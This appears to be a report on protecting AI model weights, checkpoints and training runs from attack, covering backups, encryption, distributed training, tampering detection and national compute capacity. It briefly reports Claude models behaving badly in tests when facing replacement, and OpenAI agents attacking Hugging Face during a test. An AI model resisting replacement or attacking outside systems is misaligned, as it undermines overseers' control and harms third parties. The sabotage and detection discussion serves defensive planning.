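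Security Level 5, the highest level, has since become a goal in its own right. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable state attackers. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-led a task force on reaching Level 5, guessed that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving toward Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. She stressed that the estimate was informal, and developers have had more than a year to improve since then.

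RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building designed from the start for Level 5. It would run trained models for national security and emergency response. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most sensitive components behave as specified. RAND believes the design is possible with proven technology and recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

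These protections make the model less convenient to use. In a similar design exercise, described in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) chose fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on what enters the building. They accepted that the system would be available only intermittently and that users would face delays. This would not suit a consumer chatbot, but it might be acceptable to an intelligence agency that submits a batch of documents in the evening.

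A building like this also makes backups harder, because it is designed to stop anyone from taking the weights out. The owner would have to make encrypted copies of the weights before moving them in. Otherwise a single missile could destroy the only copy. Two modest sites of this kind, far apart, would protect a model against attack better than one excellent site.

### Running a saved copy

A weights file contains numbers but no instructions. To use it, the owner needs the architecture and the serving code, which loads the numbers and runs the calculations in order. The owner also needs the tokenizer, a table that converts text into tokens, the word fragments the model processes. With the wrong tokenizer, even a perfect copy of the weights produces nonsense. These files are tiny compared with the weights and easy to forget, especially if engineers keep them in a different system.

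Software also ages, and a reader commenting on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* pointed out that restarting a retired model could be costly if its dependencies were hard to install. An archive should therefore include the whole software environment, with drivers and compilers, in a form that works without an internet connection. It should also include the safeguards, which often run as separate programs that check requests and answers. Without them, the owner must either run the model unprotected or wait. A defence ministry with twenty vetted users might accept running it unprotected for a few weeks, but a company serving the public should not. A few people also have to know how to assemble all this, and they should not all work at the site most likely to be hit.

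The minimum hardware depends on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights plus working data for the text being processed. Eight of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves very little room after loading Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits. Eight newer B200s have 1,440 gigabytes and can run it comfortably. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs, and there is also a compressed version of the model for NVIDIA's current Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, a guide to running the previous model, recommends eight H200s at 8 bits or four B200s at 4 bits. Mistral Large 4 is about 50% larger, but at 4 bits it should also just fit on four B200s. The practical minimum is therefore one server, which draws about 14 kilowatts at full load and can run on a small diesel generator.

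In an emergency, the owner might be able to run the model without GPUs. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights, about 52 billion, to produce each token. At 8 bits per weight, that means reading about 52 gigabytes from memory per token. An ordinary server with enough memory to hold the model and a memory speed of 500 gigabytes per second could produce at most ten tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person to read along, but too slow for most other uses.

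Prices give a rough idea of how many tokens a proper GPU server can produce. The cloud company Vultr advertises B200s from $3.50 an hour each, so a server with eight would rent for $28 an hour. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output. To just cover the rent at that price, the server would have to produce about 13 million tokens an hour, or 3,700 a second. The true figure could easily be half or several times that, because Mistral also charges for input, has other costs and may pay less for its chips.

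At 3,700 tokens a second, one server produces about 320 million tokens a day. That is enough to answer 16,000 analysts' questions at 20,000 tokens each, including the model's reasoning, or to complete 320 programming tasks at a million tokens each. One server could therefore support a ministry's analysts, but it would be too small for the ministry's programmers if they handed most of their work to AI.

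### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Developers regularly retire old models, and before any attack, a model may be most likely to disappear because its owner deletes it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete a model, and says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

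Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. In test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make this less likely. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The most speculative reason is that models might have interests that retirement affects.

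None of these reasons has to do with war, and the commitment doesn't specify how many copies Anthropic keeps, where they are or who holds the keys. Keeping a single copy in one building would satisfy it, even though a fire there could destroy the weights. The commitment also excludes any model that Anthropic has neither released nor used significantly within the company. That could include a newly trained model, which may be the one a rival most wants to destroy.

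Anthropic called preserving weights "a small and low-cost first step" but said that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. So far it has kept one retired model available, Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for others. Even in peacetime, a developer with a great deal of compute finds it much easier to store its old models than to run them.

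### When the weights are already public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so the weights will almost certainly survive an attack. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on the website Hugging Face on 29 October 2026. Once people in many countries have downloaded them, no attack on Mistral could destroy every copy. RAND's 2024 study concluded that once a model is published, securing particular copies of it is pointless. Users still have to check that the copy they find is genuine, and which version it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral trained the model for another three weeks between the preview and the downloadable release, so the two versions differ.

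Published models also limit how much a country loses if its own best model disappears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A government that lost every copy of its leading closed model could therefore fall back on an open-weight one only a few months behind, if it had already downloaded the weights.

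Falling back on an open-weight model may not suit every country. Chinese open-weight models score higher than Mistral's on a widely used index, according to Mistral documentation cited by news.at, but a Western government might hesitate to run one on secret material for fear of hidden flaws. A developer's unreleased models may also be further ahead of published ones than public comparisons show. Private weights are most worth preserving where no published model is nearly as good or where the owner has trained the model for a task of its own.

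### When an enemy is about to take a copy

If enemy troops are approaching a data center, the owner may want to destroy the copy of the weights there. A captured site is worth more to the enemy than a stolen file, since it may also contain the chips, the serving code and people who know how to use them. Thiergart noted that a thief can remove the safety training from stolen weights, after which the original owner has no control over what the model does.

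Encryption lets staff destroy a site's copy of the weights quickly. Instead of wiping or smashing every drive, they can erase the 32-byte key at the site and cut the power, which clears the decrypted weights from memory. The owner can still open the copies at other sites because the other key holders are elsewhere, so a false alarm interrupts service for only a few hours. An owner with only one copy must either destroy the model for good or risk handing it over, and may hesitate until it is too late. Backups therefore also help keep the weights secret, because they allow the local commander to act early.

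The goal should therefore be for the owner to keep a usable copy of the weights and for the enemy to get none. If the weights have been published, the only sensible goal is for the owner to keep a copy, because the enemy can already get one.

### When better models arrive

An obvious objection to this effort is that a saved model soon falls behind. In its study of how long models stay at the top of the index, Epoch AI counted 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led longest, for 98 days, whereas the earlier GPT-4 had led for 352.

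The seven-week figure probably overstates how quickly saved models become outdated. Epoch AI counted any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error, and losing first place doesn't show how far a model has fallen behind. The frontier's rate of improvement is a better guide. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model falls about two points behind in seven weeks, and a saved model would be 14 points behind a year after an attack. By comparison, less than nine points separate GPT-5, released in August 2025, from GPT-5.5, released the following April.

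How much it matters that a saved model falls behind newer ones depends on the work. A model that summarised intelligence reports well in March will do so equally well in December, whatever anyone else has released. In cyber defence, a year's lag could be disastrous, since an attacker with a newer model may find weaknesses that the older one misses. The attack might also slow the development of better models. If it destroyed much of the world's training compute, or the war spread to the attacker's own data centers, the saved model would remain close to the best available for longer.

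The owner can also keep improving the saved model. According to Stanciuc, Mistral raised its model's scores in coding and cyber defence with three extra weeks of training. Such training needs far less compute than starting again, so a developer that still has a modest cluster can slow a saved model's decline, while one with a single server can do little more than run the model as it is.

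## Finishing a training run in progress

An attack can stop a training run weeks before there is a finished model to save. Large runs already stop and restart several times a day because a part fails, so engineers are good at recovering from small failures, but they have almost no experience of recovering from the loss of a whole site.

### What a checkpoint contains

The weights make up only a small part of a checkpoint. Most developers train large language models with a procedure called Adam, or a variant of it. At every step, the cluster computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. One batch of examples can be misleading, so Adam doesn't act on the latest gradient alone. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (*m*) and one of their squares (*v*), and uses both to update the weight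 *w*:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here *g* is the new gradient, *η* sets the step size, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are numbers slightly below one that determine how quickly old gradients lose influence. Real implementations add small corrections. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves in larger steps than one whose gradients keep changing sign. Engineers call the two averages the optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls this state essential for restarting a run, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

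The checkpoint is larger still because it includes a more precise copy of the weights. The chips do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit copies, but a single update may change a weight by less than a hundredth of a percent, which is too small for a 16-bit number to record. The training software therefore also keeps a 32-bit master copy. *TierCheck* (2026) puts the total at 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the 16-bit copy and 12 for the master copy and the two averages. *LLMTailor* gives a matching figure, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

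At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, takes up 5.7 terabytes. A checkpoint of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes up 14.7 terabytes. Developers seldom publish exact figures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company behind TikTok, says only that checkpoints often take up terabytes. Leaving out the 16-bit copy, which can be recreated by rounding the master copy, saves only a seventh of the space.

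The other items in the checkpoint are small. It has to record the run's position in the training data, or the run will repeat some documents and skip others. It also has to record the states of the random-number generators, which affect things like the order of the examples. Without these states the run can still continue, but engineers can't reproduce it exactly, which makes later errors harder to trace.

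The developer also needs the code and settings that were in use when it saved the checkpoint. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 times in three months that ByteDance's engineers stopped a training job to change its code or data. So an old checkpoint may not work properly with the newest code.

The training data has to survive too. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, and images and video need far more space. The data changes much less than the checkpoint, so the developer can send most of it to a second site before the run begins.

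### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. J. W. Young published a simple way to balance the two in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let *T*<sub>f</sub> be the average time between failures, *T*<sub>s</sub> the time for which each save holds up training, *T*<sub>c</sub> the time between checkpoints and *T*<sub>r</sub> the time needed to restart. The time lost for each failure is

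$$\text{lost time} = \frac{T_f}{T_c}\,T_s + \frac{T_c}{2} + T_r$$

The first term is the time spent saving between one failure and the next. The second is the work to repeat, since on average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints. Restarting takes the same time whatever the interval. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to *T*<sub>c</sub> is zero:

$$-\frac{T_f T_s}{T_c^2} + \frac{1}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_c = \sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f}$$

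*FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs has a 91 percent chance of breaking down in any three-hour period. If a failure occurs every three hours and each save takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. For each failure, the run then loses about 19 minutes, half to saving and half to repeating work, which is about a tenth of its time. It would lose 33 minutes with hourly checkpoints and more than 38 with a checkpoint every five minutes.

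*Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that Young's and Daly's formulas hold only if saving and restarting are both quick compared with the time between failures. Developers have also eased the trade-off by having the chips copy their state into ordinary memory and resume training while other hardware writes it to disk, so training pauses only during the copy to memory. Wan and colleagues save a checkpoint at every training step this way and report a slowdown of less than 0.9 percent.

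The developer can use the same formula to estimate how often to send a checkpoint to another site. If the developer expects to lose a site once a year, and each off-site copy holds up training for a minute, the best interval is about 17 hours. In practice, most of the copying happens in the background, so network speed is more likely to limit how often copies can be sent. A 10-gigabit link takes 3.3 hours to carry 14.7 terabytes. If the developer starts a new transfer as soon as the last one ends, the newest complete copy is always between 3.3 and 6.5 hours old. If the link were capped at 100 megabits per second to guard against theft, each transfer would take almost two weeks, so the developer would have to send encrypted drives by courier.

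### Recovering from everyday failures

Meta trained Llama 3's largest model in 2024 on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. Hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, or roughly 470 times, according to Meta's figures, which Wan and colleagues cite. Newer runs use more chips and therefore have more failures, but developers now lose less time to each one.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's more recent experience. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, failures took up only 3 to 5 percent of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole cluster has to restart each time, recovery takes up to 10 of those minutes. Recovery involves replacing the broken machine, reloading the checkpoint and reconnecting all the GPUs. Reconnecting takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200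 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several more minutes.

Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts and the others continue. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar system for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The software drops the group of chips containing the fault and continues with the rest. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the run had to wait for healthy machines.

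| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Time spent training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 GPUs | not given | up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | several an hour | 93.4% | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Meta, whole cluster restarts | 100,000 GPUs | every 18 minutes | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues |
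| Meta, one replica restarts | 100,000 GPUs | every 18 minutes | 80% | Salpekar and colleagues |

The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because the companies count differently. Google's figure, for example, includes time the chips spent repeating earlier steps. The two figures for 100,000 GPUs are estimates based on measured recovery times.

We can infer little from these results about the loss of a site, because the systems behind them were designed for small, independent failures. Wan and colleagues keep spare machines ready and choose the number by assuming that machines fail one at a time. At the failure rate Meta reports, seven spares would be enough for a cluster of 1,200 servers, or 9,600 GPUs, on 99 days out of 100. An attack that destroyed the building would mean replacing all 1,200 servers, and it would probably destroy the spares too.

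ByteDance's system keeps backup checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the same job. This makes everyday recovery much faster because the system doesn't have to fetch them over a slow link from remote storage, but an attack that destroys the cluster would destroy the backups too. A developer that optimises only for everyday failures may therefore be less prepared for an attack than one with an older, slower system that sends its checkpoints elsewhere.

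Everyday failures also have different causes from attacks. Of the 678 unexpected interruptions that Meta's engineers classified on their 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU memory caused 155 and the cooling system caused only two. An attacker trying to stop the cluster might well target the cooling or the power supply, and Meta's record is little help in estimating how long those repairs would take.

### Losing the whole site

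Suppose an attacker destroys the only site of a 90-day run on day 60, and a replacement cluster half the size is ready 14 days later. If the newest off-site checkpoint is six hours old, the run finishes 44.5 days late: 14 days of waiting, half a day to redo the lost six hours at half speed, and 30 extra days because the remaining work also runs at half speed. Without an off-site checkpoint, the run has to start again, which takes 180 days on the smaller cluster, and it finishes 164 days late.

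If the attack comes on day 5 instead, the delay is 99.5 days with the checkpoint and 109 without it. The table shows the delays in days and adds cases for an attack on day 85 and a replacement cluster of the original size.

| Day of attack | Half-size cluster, off-site checkpoint | Half-size cluster, no checkpoint | Full-size cluster, off-site checkpoint | Full-size cluster, no checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
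| 5 | 99.5 | 109 | 14.25 | 19 |
| 60 | 44.5 | 164 | 14.25 | 74 |
| 85 | 19.5 | 189 | 14.25 | 99 |

The checkpoint preserves work the cluster has already done, so it becomes more valuable as the run goes on. With a half-size replacement cluster, it saves 9.5 days if the attack comes on day 5 and 119.5 days if it comes on day 60. The size of the replacement matters most near the start, when most of the work remains. A developer with a good checkpoint who finds a full-size cluster instead of a half-size one saves 85 days if the attack comes on day 5, but only about five if it comes on day 85.

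The checkpoint doesn't have to be very recent. A day-old checkpoint adds 1.5 days to the 44.5-day delay, while a week-old one adds 13.5 days. So a daily off-site copy provides nearly all the benefit, and a developer that already has one should next spend money on securing a replacement cluster.

Good backups also change the best time to attack. If the replacement cluster is likely to be small, an attacker would cause the longest delay by striking a well-backed-up run early and a badly backed-up one late. Early in a run, however, the attacker may not know that it has started or which cluster it is using.

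The calculation assumes that half the chips do half the work. A smaller cluster may do better than that because it fails less often. Based on Meta's figures, 32,000 GPUs would do about 70 percent as much useful work as 100,000 if every failure restarts the whole cluster. If only one replica restarts, the smaller cluster would do 38 percent as much, close to the 32 percent expected from the number of chips alone.

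Moving the run to a cluster with a different arrangement of GPUs takes some work, because the training software splits the checkpoint to suit the original arrangement and the checkpoint has to be split again. Wan and colleagues mention errors in this step as one cause of stalled jobs. The replacement chips might also be of a different make. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta reports training tens of models on both NVIDIA and AMD chips, with final errors within 0.3 percent of each other. But Meta used several thousand GPUs and compared separate runs on the two makes, so the result doesn't show that a developer can switch a frontier run from one to the other halfway through.

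The developer could also shorten the run. ByteDance's training recipe moves from general text to specialised data and long documents, and may end with a short stage that stabilises the model's final performance. After an attack on day 60, the developer could drop half of the remaining work and start the last stages early. It would then finish 14.5 days late on the half-size cluster, with a somewhat weaker model. A company facing a rival's release might prefer this to waiting another month.

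### Spreading a run over several sites

A developer can avoid waiting for a replacement if the run already spans several sites and the surviving sites can continue it. The usual method, data parallelism, gives each site a full copy of the model and its own share of every batch. At the end of each step, the sites average their gradients, so the copies stay identical. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way in multiple data centers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 93 percent of that run's time was useful, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale.

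Averaging at every step requires very fast links. At Meta, a message between two buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so each replica stays inside one building and only the averaging crosses between buildings. The buildings are close together, which helps the network but means one attack could reach several. Salpekar and colleagues measured recovery with 98,000 GPUs, but checked the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 and found no significant harm to the finished model.

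A run like this may also depend on one site more than its layout suggests. A single program coordinates all of Google's chips. If an attack destroyed the machine running it, the other data centers would presumably stop too, until engineers restarted the program elsewhere.

#### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets sites work alone for longer. It goes as follows:

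1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start.
4. The sites average these movements and apply the result to the starting weights.
5. Every site adopts the new weights and the cycle begins again.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.44 at one site and 0.48 at another. It has moved by −0.06 and −0.02, an average of −0.04, so plain averaging would give 0.46. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so if the weight moved down in earlier rounds too, it ends up a little below 0.46. The researchers found that using momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

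If the sites exchange weights every 24 steps, they send roughly a 24th as much data, but all of it at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so traffic stays steady and training continues during the exchanges. The sites still have to stay synchronized, so a stalled site can delay the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that removes this last dependence. The chips form separate groups, called learners. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for others, and sends the combined fragment back. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data and none to those that are missing. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current state from a healthy one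 while the rest keep training.

The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using eight learners, while simulating the failures of a much larger cluster. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing once a year on average, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary data parallelism, which could also drop failed groups of chips and continue. At 150,000 chips, the figures were 98 and 88 percent. With 1.2 million chips, the two methods had almost the same average scores on text tests, at 69.8 and 69.7. In tests on a smaller model, quality fell slightly with 16 learners.

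The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights in eight groups spread across the United States. Training was about as fast as in a single data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, since a developer planning a large run would reserve faster links in advance.

The largest models in these tests were far smaller than today's frontier models. Mistral Large 4 has almost 90 times as many weights as the model the team trained across the country. The method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew, which is encouraging, but the tests don't show that it would work equally well for a model with a trillion weights.

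#### What happens when a site disappears

None of these tests involved losing a whole site. In the simulations, failed chips came back after a while, and most failures affected only a small group. The closest was an experiment in which Douillard and colleagues borrowed spare computing power for part of a run. In the most extreme version, the run repeatedly grew from 4 learners to 16 and shrank back, losing three quarters of its learners each time. The finished model was about as good as one trained without the changes. The model was small, trained on 128 billion tokens, and the learners left according to plan, but the result suggests that the training algorithm can tolerate a sudden loss of computing power.

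If a 90-day run is split equally across four sites and loses one on day 60, the other three need 40 days to do the remaining 30 days of work. The run finishes about 10 days late, not counting overheads. Replacing the lost chips within 14 days cuts the delay to 3.5 days at most. Losing two sites on day 60 delays the run by 30 days, and losing one on day 5 without replacing it delays the run by about 28 days.

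The surviving sites also provide something like a continuous off-site checkpoint, since each has a nearly current copy of the weights and its own optimizer state. In the team's experiments, the sites exchanged each fragment every 24 steps. At 20 seconds a step, which is typical of Meta's large runs, the run would lose only about eight minutes of the destroyed site's work.

The syncer is a weak point. It needs only ordinary processors, which the team chose because they fail less often than AI chips, but this reliability would not help if an attack destroyed the building. The learners could continue for a while without the syncer, but they would gradually diverge. The developer should therefore have a second syncer ready at another site and still save regular checkpoints, which the team keeps as a fallback for extreme failures.

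### Reinforcement learning runs

The runs described so far are mostly pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or fixing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google says it has increased the compute for this stage but doesn't describe how such a run recovers from a failure.

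These runs should be easier to spread out, because generating attempts is inference, which distant sites can do separately. The sites need updated weights from time to time, but they send back only the attempts and scores, which are much smaller. Losing one of these sites in an attack slows the run down, while losing the cluster that updates the weights stops it until another cluster can take over.

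A checkpoint for reinforcement learning should include the tasks, the graders and the simulated computers on which the model works, along with the usual weights and optimizer state. Attempts in progress are harder to save, because a task may involve dozens of programs running at once. The developer can usually discard them and start the tasks again, which loses little work when an attempt takes a minute but more when it takes several hours. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning starts from an already trained model, which the developer can store beforehand. Even if it loses every later checkpoint, it then has to repeat only the reinforcement learning.

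OpenAI interrupted runs of this kind in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. It paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its September account of the episode. The pauses show that a developer can halt such training and resume it when the chips, files and staff are all still there, but not how it would recover if it lost any of them in an attack.

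### When a run finishes with a corrupted model

A run that finishes with a corrupted model can be worse than one that never finishes. A developer that loses its cluster to a fire knows what it has lost and can plan around it, but one that doesn't notice tampering may spend months training a flawed model and then rely on it for years. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such sabotage could escape detection because the results of a training run are hard to predict even when everything works.

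Accidental errors show how hard detection can be. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the cluster combines gradients from every chip, one bad result can affect the whole model. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, such numerical problems caused 37 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven servers, after investigations that took from hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

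Detection has since become faster. Google's software immediately repeats any step that looks suspicious and compares checksums from each chip. During the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware errors. It usually found the faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Meta similarly compares the results of all the GPUs in a server, takes the whole server out of use if one disagrees with the rest, and catches more than twice as many errors this way as with the chipmaker's own tool.

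These checks are good at finding faults in individual chips, because a healthy chip gives a different answer from a faulty one. They are much less useful against someone who has changed the data or the code, since every chip then computes the same wrong result and repeating the step produces it again. Spreading the run over several sites doesn't help either, because the damage would spread through the updates the sites share.

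How often such sabotage would succeed depends on its aim. Developers have a fair chance of spotting sabotage that makes a model noticeably worse, because they test their models throughout training and compare the results with forecasts from smaller runs. Slight damage is harder to recognise at the frontier, where there is no earlier run of the same size to compare with. A hidden flaw that appears only in rare situations may not affect test scores at all.

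Once the developer discovers the tampering, checkpoints from before it began become more valuable than later ones. Suppose the tampering began on day 20 of a 90-day run and engineers find it on day 60. They take five days to identify the cause, then resume from a clean checkpoint saved on day 20. The run finishes 45 days late, almost the same delay as if the cluster had burned down and the developer had replaced it with one half the size. If the developer had kept only the last week's checkpoints, it would have to start again, finishing 65 days late. Tampering with the data before the run began would leave no clean checkpoint.

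Research on checkpoint timing supports keeping a longer history. Saxena and colleagues recommend storing more than one checkpoint because an error may go unnoticed until after the next save. They also suggest that when detection is slow, the interval between checkpoints should be slightly longer than the detection time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) instead finds that Young's formula for the checkpoint interval remains a good approximation however long errors take to come to light. The second result seems more relevant to tampering, which might take weeks to discover. If the developer saved a checkpoint only once every few weeks, any ordinary failure could destroy weeks of good work. The developer should save often and keep some of the old copies.

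Storage is cheap enough to make this easy. One 14.7-terabyte checkpoint a day for 90 days comes to 1.3 petabytes, which fits on about 45 large hard drives. The developer could reduce these to one a week after the first month. It should store the checkpoints, with the matching code and data records, where an intruder in the training cluster can't change or delete them.

Old checkpoints also let the developer check a run independently. Google's training system can record which learners took part in each step and in what order, and then reproduce the run bit for bit. A separate team could take the checkpoint from day 30, repeat one day of training on machines that the main cluster can't reach, and compare the result with the checkpoint from day 31. A difference would reveal interference with the cluster. To also catch changes to the code or data, the team would have to use its own trusted copies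 of both. Repeating one day in every 30 would add about 3 percent to the computing the run needs, but could easily miss tampering that lasted only a few days.

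## How much national capacity would survive

A ministry with a saved model needs machines to run it on, and a developer that has lost its cluster needs another one. Whether they can find this hardware depends on how much computing capacity the country still has.

### What counts as usable capacity

A chip adds to a country's capacity only if it has power, cooling, a network connection and staff to look after it, and if its owner will use it for the purpose in question. For a given purpose, such as running a defence ministry's models, usable capacity is

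$$U = \sum_i C_i \times \min(p_i, c_i, n_i, s_i) \times a_i$$

Here *C*ᵢ is the computing power of the chips installed at site *i*. The letters in brackets are the shares of those chips that the site can power, cool, connect and staff, and *a*ᵢ is the share of the working chips that the owner will make available. The formula takes the smallest of the four shares because a chip needs power, cooling, a connection and staff to be useful.

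Suppose an attack leaves a site of 100,000 GPUs with power for 40 percent of them and cooling for 70 percent. Only 40,000 can run, and if the owner lets the government have half of those, the site contributes 20,000 GPUs. Repairing the cooling would add nothing until the site had power for more than 70 percent of its GPUs.

Figures for chip ownership overstate usable capacity even in peacetime. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, new chips can take weeks or months to start working after delivery. Working chips also deliver far less than their rated speed. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, a paper from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, assume that chips run at 80 percent of capacity in training and 40 percent in inference, and that slow memory limits them to a tenth of their theoretical speed. On these assumptions, a chip rated at one petaFLOPS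 (a million billion calculations a second) delivers 0.04 petaFLOPS of inference. (Their own example gives 0.4, apparently by mistake.) These losses apply both before and after an attack, so they hardly change the share of capacity that survives, but inference may have some slack if chips normally run at only 40 percent of capacity.

### Compute at home and abroad

Estimates of China's share of AI compute differ by a factor of five, largely because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) grouped AI supercomputers by location and found about 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups compute by owner and estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. *Securing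 the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. That would give China about a quarter of the two countries' total, but the projection counts slow and fast chips equally.

The estimate by location is the most relevant to an attack on a country's territory, though it is also the oldest. It includes machines in the country that serve foreign customers, which the government can reach through its own laws. It leaves out machines that the country's companies own abroad, where the big American cloud companies often build.

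Compute abroad would escape an attack on the home country, as PrivatBank's rented servers did, but the home government may not be able to use it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and could use these powers as leverage in a dispute. A government should therefore estimate its surviving compute both with and without what it has abroad. If a country has 80 units of compute at home and 20 abroad, and an attack destroys half of what is at home, it has 40 units it can count on and 60 if every host cooperates.

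### Training and inference

Governments also need to know what the surviving chips were used for before the attack. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. Research and development had the larger share in 2024. Clancy and Naugle say training took up nearly 70 percent of AI data center capacity until recently, and they expect inference to overtake it.

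Other sources disagree with one another about how far this shift has gone. According to Brookings, the International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has already moved "decisively" to inference, while the consultancy McKinsey expects inference to pass training in 2027. Brookings also cites a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear, because higher demand might lead developers to train larger models. An even split between training and inference is a reasonable working assumption, although the best evidence for it comes from one company.

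### How concentrated the data centers are

Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with 1,246 megawatts. The next four are Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana (1,037), OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676) and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta (636). Together the five have 28 percent of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks and as much computing power as 4.9 million of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs.

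These approximate figures come from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That ranking, dated 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts.

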